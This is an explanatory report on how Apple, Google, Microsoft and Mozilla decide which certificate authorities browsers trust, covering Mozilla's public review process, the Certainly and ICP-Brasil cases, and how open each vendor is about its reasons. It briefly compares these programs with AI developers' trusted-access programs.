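# Browser root certificate programs as a precedent for private gatekeeping of digital trust

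## How browsers decide which certificates to trust

A root certificate program is the staff, rules and procedures a software vendor uses to decide which organizations may vouch for the identity of websites. These organizations, called certificate authorities (CAs), issue certificates, which are signed files stating which cryptographic key belongs to which website. A browser accepts a certificate only if it can trace it to a CA on a list that came with the browser or the operating system. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla (the maker of Firefox) keep the lists that matter most for the web. A CA that none of them accepts can still issue certificates, but visitors to a site that uses one will see a warning instead of the page, so the CA has little to sell to the public. Specialists call this system the web public key infrastructure, or Web PKI.

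### One connection to a bank

Suppose a customer types a bank's address, bank.example, into a browser. Before sending a password, the browser must check that the machine answering belongs to the bank and not to an attacker in between, for instance on a café's wireless network. The bank's server has a secret private key and a matching public key that it gives to everyone. Only the private key can make signatures that the public key will verify, so the server can prove it is the bank's, provided the browser can identify the bank's public key. Otherwise, an attacker could pass off their own public key as the bank's.

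The certificate supplies the missing knowledge. In simplified form, the check runs as follows:

1. The server sends its certificate, which contains the name bank.example, the server's public key, the dates between which the certificate is valid, and the signature of the CA that issued it. The server also sends a second certificate, which belongs to the CA.
2. The browser checks that the name matches the address and that the certificate has not expired.
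3. The browser takes the public key in the second certificate and uses it to verify the signature on the first. The second certificate is an intermediate certificate: it carries a signature from a certificate higher up, and it lets its holder issue certificates in turn.
4. The browser verifies the signature on the intermediate in the same way, and continues upward until it reaches a root certificate, the CA's own top-level certificate. The CA signs its root with its own key, so that signature is no evidence that the CA deserves trust.
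5. The browser looks for the root in its root store, the list of root certificates that it trusts by default. If the root is there, and the server shows that it holds the matching private key, the page loads.

Purushothaman, Thompson and Abdou (2022) explain in *Position Paper* that a certificate chain of any length must end at a certificate in the root store for the browser to verify the server's identity. Steps 2 to 4 involve arithmetic and checking dates, while step 5 depends on the vendor's earlier judgement about the CA.

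A root certificate is hard to replace because the new one has to reach millions of devices. A CA therefore keeps the root's private key offline and does its daily signing with intermediate certificates, which it can replace without changing any root store.

Older devices carry lists of trusted roots that predate a new root. A cross-signature gets around this by having a CA that browsers already trust sign the newcomer's certificate as well, so that an old device can follow the chain to a root it knows. *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)* (Wilson, 2026), a notice from Mozilla's root program, advises websites that must serve visitors with outdated root stores to send cross-signed chains, which work for both old and new software. Because cross-signing lets one CA extend browsers' trust in it to another CA, root programs require CAs to disclose cross-signatures.

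Sometimes a CA has to revoke a certificate, or withdraw it early, because someone has stolen the private key or because the CA should never have issued it. The CA publishes a list of revoked certificates for browsers to download, or runs a server that answers queries about individual certificates. Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* on Chrome's root store describes serious gaps in both methods at the scale of the web. Some lists approach 100 megabytes, queries time out or reveal a person's browsing to third parties, and an attacker on the local network can block them. By default, Chrome uses a list that Google sends to the browser. It blocks every revoked CA certificate, but it blocks website certificates only if the CA revoked them for particular reasons, such as a stolen key. A revoked certificate can therefore keep working for some visitors until it expires.

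### Why one bad authority endangers every site

The five steps don't check whether the bank chose the CA that signed the certificate. If the bank bought its certificate from DigiCert, a large American CA, and any other CA in the root store issues a thief a certificate for bank.example, the thief's chain also passes every step. The thief still has to redirect the customer's traffic to their own server, but anyone who controls a wireless network or an internet provider can do that. *Tracing Your Roots* (Ma, Austgen and colleagues, 2021) describes each trusted root as a single point of widespread failure because whoever compromises one can impersonate nearly every site on the web.

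A trusted CA can vouch for any website, however few certificates it issues. Most certificates come from a few large CAs. By a count on the industry blog Unmitigated Risk, the Internet Security Research Group, the nonprofit behind the free CA Let's Encrypt, had issued 46.5% of all unexpired certificates, DigiCert 22.2% and Sectigo 11.9%. Fina had about 201, less than 0.00002% of the total. Microsoft trusted Fina, while Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not. Windows and Edge would therefore accept a Fina certificate for any website, just as they would accept one from Let's Encrypt.

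Website owners can publish a record in the domain name system, the internet's address directory, naming the CAs that may issue certificates for their domain. Because the CAs themselves check this record, it prevents mistakes by careful CAs but doesn't stop a dishonest one. Certificate Transparency, a system of public certificate logs, helps owners spot a false certificate, but only after a CA has issued it. The main protection is still the vendor's choice of which CAs to list, and each CA it adds is another that could fail.

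### The four programs and who copies them

The table sets each program beside its vendor's share of web use, by StatCounter's figures for September 2026.

| Root program | Browsers that use its list | Vendor's browser share | Root certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Chrome, except on iPhones and iPads | Chrome 65.6% | At most two per CA from September 2027 |
| Apple | Safari; also Chrome on iPhones and iPads | Safari 18.7% | 159 (2022) |
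| Microsoft | Edge on Windows | Edge 6.3% | 346 |
| Mozilla | Firefox | Firefox 2.9% | 144 for websites (October 2025) |

The counts come from different dates and do not all measure the same thing. Apple's figure is from Purushothaman and colleagues and covers the whole store, including roots for purposes such as signing email. Microsoft's comes from Unmitigated Risk's *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory*, which presents a public dashboard of data on CAs. *New Lists of Mozilla Root CAs* (Wilson, 2025) counts only the roots that Mozilla trusts for websites. That number has probably fallen, because Wilson announced in April 2026 that Mozilla would remove 14 roots entirely and stop trusting about a dozen more for websites. Google itself publishes the Chrome list, and its *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) sets the limit of two per CA but allows temporary exceptions.

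When Purushothaman and colleagues compared Apple's, Microsoft's and Mozilla's lists in 2022, they found 503 distinct root certificates, of which all three vendors trusted only 123. These differences had little effect on ordinary browsing. Among roughly 585,000 trusted website and other end-user certificates in the database of Censys, a service that scans the internet, only 27 were trusted by just one vendor. This is probably because a few large CAs, which every vendor accepts, issue almost all certificates. A longer list therefore gives users access to very few additional sites, but each extra CA could issue certificates that allow someone to impersonate any site.

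Browser share is also a poor guide to a program's reach, especially Mozilla's. Mozilla's own browser has under 3% of web use, but its program supplies the starting list for many phones and servers. Ma and colleagues took ten minutes of traffic from a large content delivery network in April 2021 and identified the root store behind 77% of the 200 most common client programs. They then added operating systems and code libraries and collected 619 historical versions of ten root stores. Nearly all the software drew its roots from Apple, Microsoft or Mozilla. Oracle runs a fourth independent program, for Java, but few web clients depend on it, and Chrome was still moving to a list of its own. Every copied list in their data came from Mozilla's, including those used by Android, Linux distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu, and NodeJS, which runs JavaScript programs outside the browser.

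Ma and colleagues found that some copies of Mozilla's list were almost two years behind the original. Many copies could also record only whether a root was trusted, whereas Mozilla can attach conditions, such as accepting a CA's older certificates and refusing its newer ones. When Mozilla partly withdrew trust from the CA Symantec, Debian and Ubuntu could not copy the partial restriction and ended up trusting Symantec roots again. After Mozilla released its lists as plain certificate files in October 2025, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda replied to Wilson that applications would certainly use the files as they stood, and that software relying on such files often misses the conditions.

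### How vendors came to hold the lists

Software vendors took on the job of deciding which certificates to trust without any law assigning it to them. In the mid-1990s Netscape, then the leading browser maker, designed the encryption protocol SSL so that people could safely send card numbers to online shops. A browser needs some keys to start from when it verifies signatures, so Netscape built them into its browser. Microsoft did the same with Internet Explorer. Netscape released its browser's source code in 1998, and the Mozilla project took over both the code and the root list. In the collection of Ma and colleagues, the oldest version of that list dates from October 2000 and the oldest version of Apple's from 2002. Chrome mostly relied on the operating system's list until Google launched its own program in September 2022. Google now adds and removes roots "as it deems appropriate at its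 sole discretion". *WebPKI and governance of Trust* (2023) is a case study of this arrangement, in which private firms supply a global collective good in a field where states are reluctant to share information or cede authority.

### Common rules, a common database and audits

Each vendor writes its own policy, but the four share many basic rules. CAs and browser vendors vote on these common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, so CAs help decide rules that bind them. The Forum's *2026-02-12 Minutes of the Forum* (2026) lists staff from the CAs DigiCert, Sectigo and GlobalSign as attending alongside staff from Apple, Google and Mozilla.

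The Forum's main product is the Baseline Requirements, the minimum rules for issuing and managing website certificates. They cover areas such as how a CA must verify that an applicant controls a domain and how it must protect its keys. Google requires every CA in its store to follow the latest version, and according to its policy, no single organization, including Google, can grant exceptions. Vendors can add stricter requirements or align their existing ones with the common rules. *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (Mozilla, 2026) presents version 3.1 of Mozilla's policy, which aligned its requirements on planning for mass revocations with the Baseline Requirements. The common rules do not determine which CAs a vendor must trust, so a CA can comply with all of them and still be left off a vendor's list.

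Several root programs jointly set up the Common CA Database (CCADB) so that CAs can submit their applications, audits and disclosures in one place. The CCADB's policy (2026) requires a CA to report each new intermediate certificate, including cross-signatures, within seven days of issuing it and before it is put into use. The CA must also keep an English-language document describing its practices publicly available and follow it strictly.

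The programs rely on outside auditors for evidence that CAs do what they promise. These auditors work under one of two schemes. WebTrust is an accounting-profession scheme whose licensed practitioners include large firms such as EY and PwC. The other uses standards from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), and accredited assessment bodies carry out the audits. Under either scheme, a CA that issues website certificates needs a general audit, a network security audit and an audit against the Baseline Requirements, and it must file the results within 92 days of the end of the audited period. The CA hires and pays the auditor, but a program can demand another audit if it finds the first inadequate, and can require a different firm if necessary. A CA does not normally lose its place in a program because of an adverse finding. The CCADB policy treats findings mainly as a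 means of improvement, which also gives CAs less reason to hide problems from their auditors.

Some AI developers now make related choices through trusted-access programs. They vet organizations and give approved ones access to their strongest models for finding and fixing weaknesses in computer systems. Attackers could use the same abilities. Root programs are an older case of private firms deciding whom others may trust, with more than two decades of admissions, refusals and removals. How much of that experience can help an AI developer tell defenders from attackers, and where would the comparison mislead it?

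## Admitting an authority through public review at Mozilla

Mozilla reviews new CAs in public, and anyone can read an application, question the applicant and object before the decision. Much other software copies Mozilla's list, so the decision also affects people who don't use Firefox. Mozilla charges no fee, and its root store policy bases admission on the risk to typical users of its products. New applicants have to show why they need a place on the list. According to Mozilla's *CA/Application Process*, some would do better to operate under a CA already on it.

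### What the applicant prepares

A CA applies with a root certificate. It must have generated the certificate's private key in a ceremony, a formal procedure that an outside auditor watches and attests to in writing. Since July 2026 Mozilla has accepted only keys that are at most five years old when the CA applies. Audits must cover the key without a gap from the day of the ceremony, because someone who copied it during an unaudited month could use the copy years later.

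The longest document is usually the certification practice statement, the CA's public account of how it checks customers, issues certificates and revokes them. Mozilla found that some CAs gave extensive detail while others offered general descriptions or pointed to other documents. By July 2027 every CA on the list must replace words such as "promptly" and "periodically" with actual limits wherever it reasonably can. It must also publish the statement in a text format with a public version history, so readers can see any changes.

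The applicant adds a self-assessment, no more than a year old, that maps its practices to the programs' requirements. A new applicant also writes a value statement, with evidence of how its admission would benefit Mozilla's users. A CA that only duplicates existing services would add risk for little benefit. Mozilla's *CA/Root Inclusion Overview* suggests evidence on the markets and languages the applicant serves, its reliability and its readiness for automation.

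A CA that wants to issue website certificates must support automated issuance for each type it plans to offer. It proves this by running public test sites and renewing their certificates at least every 30 days.

### From filing to Firefox

The applicant enters its root and documents in the shared database, the CCADB, and opens an entry in Bugzilla, Mozilla's public issue tracker. Labels on the Bugzilla entry show which stage the application has reached. Mozilla publishes these ideal times:

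| Stage | Ideal time |
|---|---|
| Preparation by the CA | 2–8 weeks |
| Completeness check | 1–3 weeks |
| Detailed verification | 6–12 weeks |
| Public discussion | 6 weeks |
| Last call, decision and release in Firefox | 6–12 weeks |
| Total | 4–8 months |

The total appears to leave out preparation, since the other stages add up to 19 to 33 weeks. It is based on complete documents, successful tests and prompt replies from the CA. Mozilla's description of the application process gives a longer figure for new CAs, typically "up to two years".

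In the completeness check, Mozilla's staff make sure that the documents are public, the links work and someone has run the basic tests. During detailed verification, they compare the practice statement with the self-assessment and the rules, look for gaps between audits, examine the evidence from the key ceremony and test whether the revocation services work as the CA promised. Part of this review can overlap with the public discussion.

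The discussion takes place on a mailing list that the root programs share, under rules set by the CCADB's steering committee. Each discussion runs for six continuous weeks, and no more than three run at once. One discussion can serve applications to several programs, though each program makes its own decision. The program that opened the discussion can extend it, and at the end posts a summary of the questions the CA left unanswered and any objections. Mozilla can put an application on hold until the CA fixes a problem.

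Mozilla then announces on its mailing list whether it intends to approve or reject the request, and allows seven days for final objections. If it approves the request, its engineers add the root to NSS, the code library that holds Firefox's list. They usually batch such changes about every three months. The CA tests its root in a test version of Firefox, and users receive it in a later release.

### Who goes first

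*Prioritization of Root CA Inclusion Requests* (Wilson, 2021) describes how Mozilla ranks applications from P1 to P5. P1 is for a CA with a good compliance history that is replacing a root already on the list. P2 is for well-prepared, responsive applicants with a good record, and P5 is for those that are slow to answer or have much work left. Mozilla weighs ten factors, the first three being how well the applicant fits the Mozilla Manifesto (its statement of principles for the internet), compliance history, and whether the applicant is replacing an existing root. A newcomer has no root to replace, so it can't reach P1 however good its documents are. This protects websites that depend on an ageing root, but it makes new competitors wait longer.

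On March 11, 2026 there were 30 requests on the books, by the count of Wilson (2026), in *Mozilla News*:

- 10 were waiting for the CA to provide data.
- 15 were in verification.
- 3 were ready for discussion or in document review.
- 1, from Cybertrust Japan, was in public discussion.
- 1 had recently received approval, and none was awaiting it.

Most of the waiting thus happens before the public discussion starts, and applicants cause some of it themselves. Mozilla's *CA/Dashboard* assigns the next step to the CA in the first group, and to Mozilla, the CA or both in the second.

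The number of requests had barely changed in a year. The *Final F2F 65 Minutes from Toronto Meeting*, from June 2025, recorded 29, the same as at the previous meeting. In *June 2025 Mozilla News*, Wilson (2025) set a goal of speeding up the steps before public discussion by improving Mozilla's internal processes. In October 2025, Mozilla (2025) counted 16 requests waiting for data and 15 in verification. By March, the first group had shrunk by six, but the second had not shrunk.

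### Certainly's application

Certainly, a CA owned by the American cloud company Fastly, set out to issue website certificates to Fastly's customers. Wayne Thayer, who had previously managed Mozilla's CA policy, applied on Certainly's behalf. Thayer's *Add Certainly R1 and E1 Root Certificates*, the public Bugzilla entry, shows that Mozilla first ranked the request P3 and then raised it to P2. Mozilla moved it to detailed document review on January 28, 2022.

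Three weeks later GoDaddy, a large CA already on the list, announced that it wanted to cross-sign two of Certainly's intermediate certificates, and Randall (2022) opened the debate on its behalf in *Public Discussion of GoDaddy cross-signing two Certainly Intermediate Certificates*. Cross-signing would let Firefox accept Certainly's certificates even if Mozilla had not yet admitted Certainly's own roots. Mozilla's rules left most of the vetting to GoDaddy, followed by at least three weeks of public comment, and did not require a value statement.

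Ryan Sleevi, who regularly reviewed practice statements on the list, objected that this would let Certainly "jump the queue". Sleevi argued that an intermediate certificate can harm users as much as a root can, so Mozilla should finish its own review first. Dimitris Zacharopoulos, of the Greek CA HARICA, replied that a newcomer under GoDaddy's supervision was safer than one on its own. Thayer called Sleevi's proposal a retroactive change of policy.

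On February 21 Andrew Ayer, another outsider, found a real fault in Certainly's practice statement. Certainly checked who controlled a domain mainly through ACME, a protocol that automates the check, but the statement also allowed manual methods "similar to" those in ACME in exceptional cases. The Baseline Requirements permit only the methods they list, because a method a CA devises itself might let someone obtain a certificate for another person's site. Ayer concluded that GoDaddy's vetting could not replace Mozilla's. Thayer answered that the sentence referred to a manual version of a permitted check, and that Certainly had never used the manual version. Certainly deleted the sentence from the next version of the statement, dated March 1.

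On March 4 Ben Wilson, who manages Mozilla's root program, read the new version and found nothing that broke the rules. Two days later Sleevi posted ten concerns after what he called a quick scan. For example, the statement left out some required certificate fields, and one sentence suggested that Certainly might settle disputes over domain names itself. Most were about loose or inconsistent wording and did not point to an unsafe practice. In April Thayer promised changes on eight of them, but Certainly kept its right to refuse a domain name in case of unforeseen circumstances.

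Mozilla announced on March 11 that it intended to approve the cross-signing. Wilson reasoned that these intermediates could not create further CAs and that Mozilla could block them more easily than it could remove a root. He also gave weight to GoDaddy's thorough vetting, since GoDaddy was putting its own root at risk. Sleevi argued instead that Mozilla would hardly ever remove so large a CA, because doing so would disrupt too many websites. He concluded that GoDaddy had less to fear from a careless review and that a failure at Certainly would be harder to clean up. Ayer's discovery supports Sleevi's doubts about delegated vetting, though one missed sentence is weak evidence about the rest of GoDaddy's work.

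The discussion of Certainly's own roots was much quieter. Wilson (2022), in *Public Discussion of Certainly's Root Inclusion Request*, opened it on April 4 for three weeks, the period that applied at the time. Nobody raised an objection or a question then or during the seven-day last call that began on April 26. Mozilla then approved the roots, and on May 11 it confirmed the cross-signing. Cross-signing did not get Certainly ahead of the root process, but it still helped Certainly reach people with older browsers.

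Kathleen Wilson's *Add "Certainly Root R1" and "Certainly Root E1" root certificates to NSS* covers the last step. When Thayer tried the test version of Firefox, one site's certificate still traced to GoDaddy's root. Thayer's existing browser profile was the cause, and the site worked as expected with a new one. The roots shipped in Firefox 103 in July 2022, six months after the document review began. The application included audits dated June 30, 2021, so the whole process took less than 13 months.

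### What public review gains and what it costs

Outsiders improved Certainly's practice statement twice in two weeks, after GoDaddy's staff had already checked it. During the debate, GoDaddy also posted its review files after Zacharopoulos recommended it. Wilson's notice of approval summarized the objections and gave Mozilla's reasons for the decision, so anyone who doubts it can compare those reasons with what Certainly has done since.

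Some questions from outsiders reveal no fault in the applicant. In *Public Discussion of DigiCert's Inclusion Request* (2022), Sleevi asked about an apparent gap in DigiCert's audits. Brenda Bernal of DigiCert replied that the auditors had covered every trusted certificate and attributed the apparent gap to the way the CCADB linked cross-signed roots. The exchange still gave the programs a reason to check their own database.

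The larger weakness is that few people do this work. Seven outsiders joined the debate over GoDaddy's plan, and only Ayer and Sleevi pointed to specific faults in the practice statement. Nobody commented when the roots themselves came up for discussion. The empty thread could mean either that the earlier debate had satisfied everyone or that no one had read the documents. Mozilla requires the CAs on its list to follow these discussions but only encourages them to contribute. On its page about the application process, Mozilla calls help with reviewing applications its "most pressing need".

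Objections don't bind Mozilla either. Its policy commits it to a public process but puts it "under no obligation to explain the reasoning behind any inclusion decision", so the detailed answer it gave Certainly's critics was voluntary. One argument for this freedom is that a vendor may have good grounds for suspicion that it can't prove or publish. It may suspect, for instance, that a CA issues certificates without website owners' knowledge, which is an example Mozilla lists, or have doubts about who owns an applicant. But a CA that gets no reasons can't tell what to fix, and outsiders can't tell whether Mozilla treats similar applicants alike. Anyone who objects to a decision can appeal to the Firefox Technical Leadership Module Committee, which makes the final decision.

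### What the documents leave out

Mozilla approved Certainly before an auditor had reported on a full period of its operations. The audits of June 2021 were point-in-time audits, which examine a CA's controls on a single date. The first audit of a longer period was to run from July 1, 2021. The reviewers could judge how Certainly had designed its controls, but had little evidence of how well the staff applied them from month to month. Under its current policy, Mozilla asks applicants for audits of whole periods, which narrows this gap.

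Ordinary audit reports still contain little about the controls a CA uses or how the auditor tested them. For audit periods that begin in July 2027 or later, Mozilla will require CAs trusted for websites to obtain a detailed controls report with that information, including the test results and any deficiencies. Mozilla can demand the report within 30 days and may use it when it evaluates a new root. The report need not be public, because it could help an attacker, so the volunteers on the mailing list will lack some of the best evidence of how a CA works.

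Even a review of a full set of documents can miss a fault that no rule mentions. The CA/Browser Forum's (2026) minutes for October 22 describe a recent incident in which intermediate certificates had weak keys for ECDSA, a common signature method whose private key is a number that should be too large to guess. The Baseline Requirements had explicit quality checks for keys of the older RSA type, but none for ECDSA keys built on small numbers. Comparing a practice statement with the rules line by line would not have prompted a reviewer to ask about such keys.

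Wilson reported in March 2026 that the causes of CA incidents had shifted from manual mistakes to the design of automated systems, which often did not fully enforce the written rules. A good compliance record also offers limited reassurance. In April 2024, Mozilla's *CA/Dashboard* listed a request for new roots from emSign, the brand of the Indian CA eMudhra, as P2, the rank for well-prepared applicants with a history of compliance. eMudhra later had a failure that required an emergency response.

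## What Google, Apple and Microsoft publish about their decisions

All four programs publish rules that a CA must meet, but they differ in how much outsiders can learn about a particular decision. In *Updates to the CCADB Root Inclusion Public Discussion Process*, Wilson (2026) announced a new public report for each application that reaches the six-week discussion. The report shows which of the four programs the CA has applied to, the CA's statement of its value to each, and the status of each application. Wilson's list of the report's main contents doesn't include a program's reasons for its decision.

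| | Mozilla | Google | Apple | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Public policy and ranking factors | Public policy; value must exceed risk | Public policy; list of "positive signals" | Public requirements; benefit to Microsoft's customers |
| Applications | Public tracker and discussion | Shared database and public discussion | Status in shared database | New CAs apply by email; closed in March 2026 |
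| Reasons for refusal | Often public, never owed | Typical grounds public; none owed in a given case | None known | May refuse for "no reason at all" |
| Reasons for removal | Discussed on a public list | Published for major removals | Notices of what loses trust | Notices of what changes |
| Notice | Seven-day last call before admission | 90 days for some breaches | Two release deadlines a year | Email, effective when sent |
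| Appeal | Committee of Firefox's technical leaders | Chrome's leadership, by a 2020 statement | None known | Only a request for exception from an order to revoke |
| Contract or fee | No fee | Policy mentions neither | None known | Contract, no fee |

Google explains its major removals in detail. Apple and Microsoft are more opaque, although Microsoft began to open up its rules in 2026.

### Google's test of value against risk

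Google trusts a root only if its value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk, and it applies the same test to roots already on its list. Under version 1.8 of its policy, Google selects roots based on "publicly available and verified information", such as CCADB records, and its own continuing reviews. A CA shows value mainly by issuing website certificates, with valid ones appearing across the internet and Chrome relying on them when people browse. Google Chrome's *Chrome Browser Update* (March 2025) applied the test to unused roots, which issue only test certificates and add risk without benefiting users.

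A new CA can't show much use before browsers trust it, unless another CA has cross-signed its certificates, but it can point to its practices. The February version of Google Chrome's *Apply for Inclusion* (2025) suggests serving several countries in their own languages, giving website owners free help, issuing certificates that expire well before the permitted maximum, and running a Certificate Transparency log. None of these guarantees admission. An outsider can check much of the evidence, but Google attaches no weights to these practices, so the outsider can't work out how much value would offset a given risk.

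Google first checks that an application is complete, then waits for the public discussion, and then reviews everything in detail. It promises no deadline. If it changes its policy while it is verifying an application, it sends the application back, and the CA has to meet the new rules before resubmitting. Google issued versions 1.6, 1.7 and 1.8 of the policy between February 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, a slow application could be sent back more than once.

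The February page also lists typical grounds for refusal. They include:

- certificates meant mainly for something other than websites, such as medical devices
- any past help with intercepting people's connections, even if the attempt failed
- false information, or long delays in answering questions
- a public discussion that casts doubt on the CA's honesty or reliability
- an owner linked to a certificate that Chrome or any other public program has distrusted.

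Under the last ground, Google can count a CA's removal from another program against it years later, so the four programs' judgements are not fully independent. Google can make a rejected CA wait before reapplying, or refuse all its future applications. Under the May version of the page, Google Chrome is still "not obligated to justify any inclusion decision", so Google could ban a CA permanently without telling it which ground the ban rests on.

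Google is more open about removals. It published its reasons for deciding to stop trusting new certificates from the Taiwanese CA Chunghwa Telecom and the Hungarian CA Netlock, which Information Security Buzz summarized as continuing compliance failures, broken promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress. Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.6* (2025) names four factors that matter after an incident: whether the CA understands the cause, whether it commits to a convincing fix by a stated date, how it handled earlier incidents, and how badly the incident affected security. Google doesn't normally discuss public incident reports with the CA in private, so outsiders can read the same reports as Google and judge whether its decision was reasonable, although they must guess how it weighed the factors.

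Google also publishes some proposed rules before adopting them. Chrome's *Moving Forward, Together* describes how Google first proposed removing roots after seven years, then extended the limit to 15 after CAs commented and Google studied how widely software had added existing roots.

### Why Google left the other vendors' lists

Google announced its program almost two years before launching it. In *Announcing the Chrome Root Program*, Sleevi (2020) wrote on Google's behalf that the choice of CAs is closely tied to the code that checks certificates. Chrome had relied on each operating system's code and list of trusted CAs, and Google was replacing that code with its own. A vendor that controls both the code and the list can restrict a CA in ways that another vendor's software may not support.

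Sleevi called Mozilla's program the "gold standard" and promised to use its public discussions instead of starting separate ones. But Sleevi also described root decisions as product decisions, so Chrome's leadership would settle disputes about Chrome's list. Google would rank applications by their benefit to security and give priority to CAs replacing old roots. Kathleen Wilson, then in charge of Mozilla's CA policy, replied that perhaps Mozilla should also stop processing applications in order of arrival. Mozilla then introduced a ranking from P1 to P5 in 2021, so Google's private priorities had already begun to influence the public program.

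### What Apple tells applicants

Apple publishes a policy and a timetable but little about individual cases. Purushothaman and colleagues compared the vendors in 2022 and found that Apple gave the least information on admission, not much more than a few brief criteria. Apple has since moved its policy to GitHub, a public site for sharing code and documents.

In March, Apple (2026) told CAs that it favours applicants that clearly intend to limit their number of roots and whose practice statements measurably meet its requirements. It also favours CAs already on the list that replace multi-purpose roots with single-purpose ones. Apple makes its final decisions by the end of January for systems released around March, and by the end of June for those released around September. A CA that just misses one deadline may wait about half a year for the next release. Google says Chrome usually receives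 a changed list within 24 hours of the list's release.

Some of Apple's questions become public because applicants publish their answers. In its *Values and Benefits Statement* (2025), the American CA IdenTrust says it aligns with Apple's policy on privacy by collecting only the personal data it needs to issue a certificate, and only from applicants or the registration authorities it trusts. Outsiders can read IdenTrust's argument but not Apple's assessment of it.

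A decision by Apple alone can end a CA's website certificate business. The SSL Store's *Changes to Trusted Root Certificates in Mac OS Sierra and iOS 10* reported that the Turkish CA TURKTRUST suspended its website certificate business after Apple didn't add its new roots. Its existing root was due to expire in December 2017, after which its certificates would have stopped working on Apple devices. Few websites will buy a certificate that fails on every iPhone, even if other vendors accept it. Visitors can't avoid the failure by switching to Chrome, because Apple's policies prevent Chrome on iPhones from using Google's list.

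Apple announces restrictions, but its notices can leave even specialists unsure what they mean. After Apple extended its distrust of the CA Entrust to certificates for email and for brand logos in email, the host in *Apple Extends Entrust Distrust to S/MIME and VMC*, who works for the rival CA Sectigo, had only the notice to go on and had asked contacts at Apple to confirm what it meant. A CA without such contacts would have had to rely on its own reading.

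### Microsoft's terms

In March 2026 Microsoft was not accepting new CAs. Microsoft's *New CA Application* gave no reason or reopening date and told applicants to check back later, but it still described the usual procedure. A CA emails a form and joins a queue. Microsoft then vets the CA's management, operations and ownership, reads its practice statement and judges whether admitting it would benefit Microsoft's customers. Microsoft can give preliminary approval with a deadline for remaining work, such as audits, and emails the CA its decision. An approved CA signs a contract but pays no fee.

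Microsoft can reject a CA "for any reason or no reason at all", wording that also appears in its July 2015 requirements. In practice, Microsoft gives applicants no more right to an explanation than Google does, but Google at least lists the usual grounds for rejection.

The contract also gives Microsoft power over individual certificates. Under the *Program Requirements*, Microsoft can ask a CA to revoke any certificate that Microsoft considers contrary to the program's aims. The CA has 24 hours to revoke the certificate or request an exception. Microsoft decides whether to grant the exception, and if it refuses, the CA has another 24 hours to revoke the certificate. Neither company has to make any part of this process public.

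Microsoft publishes changes to its list of trusted root certificates. For example, Microsoft's *April 2022 Deployment Notice* (2022) names four new roots from Cybertrust Japan and gives a digital fingerprint for each. Outsiders can use the fingerprints to check exactly what changed, but not to learn why Microsoft decided to trust Cybertrust Japan.

Microsoft's rules are becoming more open. In *Microsoft Face to Face 67 Presentation*, Goodley (2026) announced that Microsoft had moved its policy to GitHub and would take comments there from March 10 to April 1. One proposal would require CAs to report all incidents, even minor ones, on Mozilla's public tracker. Microsoft planned to apply this requirement from April 1, two weeks before the final policy was due, so the comments had little chance of changing it. A later phase, "Operational Transparency", is due in the first half of 2027. These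 changes mostly make public what CAs do, and Microsoft could adopt all of the March proposals and still refuse an applicant without giving a reason.

### How Let's Encrypt reached the four vendors' products

Let's Encrypt, now the largest CA, has had its own root, ISRG Root X1, since June 2015. Almost two years passed between the first vendor's acceptance of that root and the last's.

| Date | Step |
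|---|---|
| October 2015 | IdenTrust cross-signs Let's Encrypt's intermediate certificates |
| September 2016 | Apple includes the root in iOS 10 |
| November 2016 | Mozilla includes it in Firefox 50 |
| December 2016 | Google includes it in Android 7.1.1 |
| End of July 2018 | Microsoft's products trust it directly |

Chrome had no root list of its own in those years, so Android's date is the nearest equivalent for Google. Visitors to websites hardly noticed the differences in dates, because the major vendors already trusted IdenTrust, whose cross-signature allowed their software to accept Let's Encrypt certificates. Let's Encrypt could therefore issue certificates to the public from the start, and they were widely used before Microsoft trusted Let's Encrypt's own root.

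Microsoft's delay could have come from doubts about Let's Encrypt, but also from the timing of the application, missing documents or a queue. Mozilla kept a public file on its own review where outsiders could look for the cause of a delay, but Microsoft's terms didn't require such a record. An unexplained wait that long could have kept a CA without a partner like IdenTrust out of the market.

### Brazil's certificate for a Google domain

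Microsoft has accepted many CAs that the other vendors have not. Purushothaman and colleagues found that Microsoft's roots came from 133 organizations, 69 of which appeared on neither Apple's nor Mozilla's list. Apple's roots came from 59 organizations and Mozilla's from 55. The gap was widest for government roots. Microsoft trusted 61 of these, and 49 of them were on none of the other lists in the study. Yet almost none of the website certificates in their data depended on Microsoft's trust alone.

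ICP-Brasil, the Brazilian government's certificate system, was among the CAs that only Microsoft trusted. Ryan Hurst, who writes Unmitigated Risk, traced the warning signs back to 2020, when ICP-Brasil certificates in public logs had invalid domain names and malformed web addresses. In August 2024 ICP-Brasil announced that it would stop issuing publicly trusted website certificates, but that November it issued one for google.com.

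Hurst thinks someone probably wanted the certificate to intercept traffic. Whoever held its private key could have posed as Google to software that relied on Microsoft's list, though the certificate alone doesn't prove that this was the purpose.

Microsoft had a rule that should have prevented this. It requires government CAs to issue website certificates only under their own government's domains, which it lists in each contract. Purushothaman and colleagues had noted in 2022 that it was unclear whether any software enforced the limit. A contract gives Microsoft grounds to act after a breach, but it can't stop a CA from signing a certificate. Google reserves the right to build such limits into Chrome, which would then reject the CA's certificates for any other domain.

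Secrecy only partly explains the failure. The faulty certificates of 2020 were in public logs, where Microsoft could find them as easily as anyone else. But Microsoft had no published test like Google's, which weighs a CA's continuing value against its risk. By its own account, ICP-Brasil had no more website certificates to offer after August 2024, so trusting it for new ones brought users no benefit. Hurst recommends that every program regularly review each CA's value and remove those that don't justify the risk. It would also have helped if Microsoft had been required to explain publicly why it still trusted a CA that was leaving the business.

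### The argument over private reasons

Vendors have three main arguments for keeping some of their reasons private. One is legal risk. A vendor that publicly calls a CA dishonest may face a lawsuit, especially if its evidence is incomplete or comes from a confidential source. Accusing a government's CA may also have political consequences. Hurst, a critic of the current system, acknowledges that these concerns have held vendors back from treating government CAs differently.

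Another argument for withholding information is that public debate about a CA's unfixed security hole could show attackers where to look. In the 2020 announcement, Sleevi asked CAs to tell Google privately in such cases, which he called "truly rare and exceptional", but still expected a public report eventually. The risk justifies delaying publication, but not withholding the information permanently.

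The third argument is that a vendor knows what its own software can enforce and what its users need, so it may reasonably reach a different decision from its competitors. Mozilla makes the same point about its list, which it ties to the capabilities of the software it distributes, but it still discusses applications in public. Differences between products are a reason for separate decisions, and a vendor can usually explain those differences without helping an attacker.

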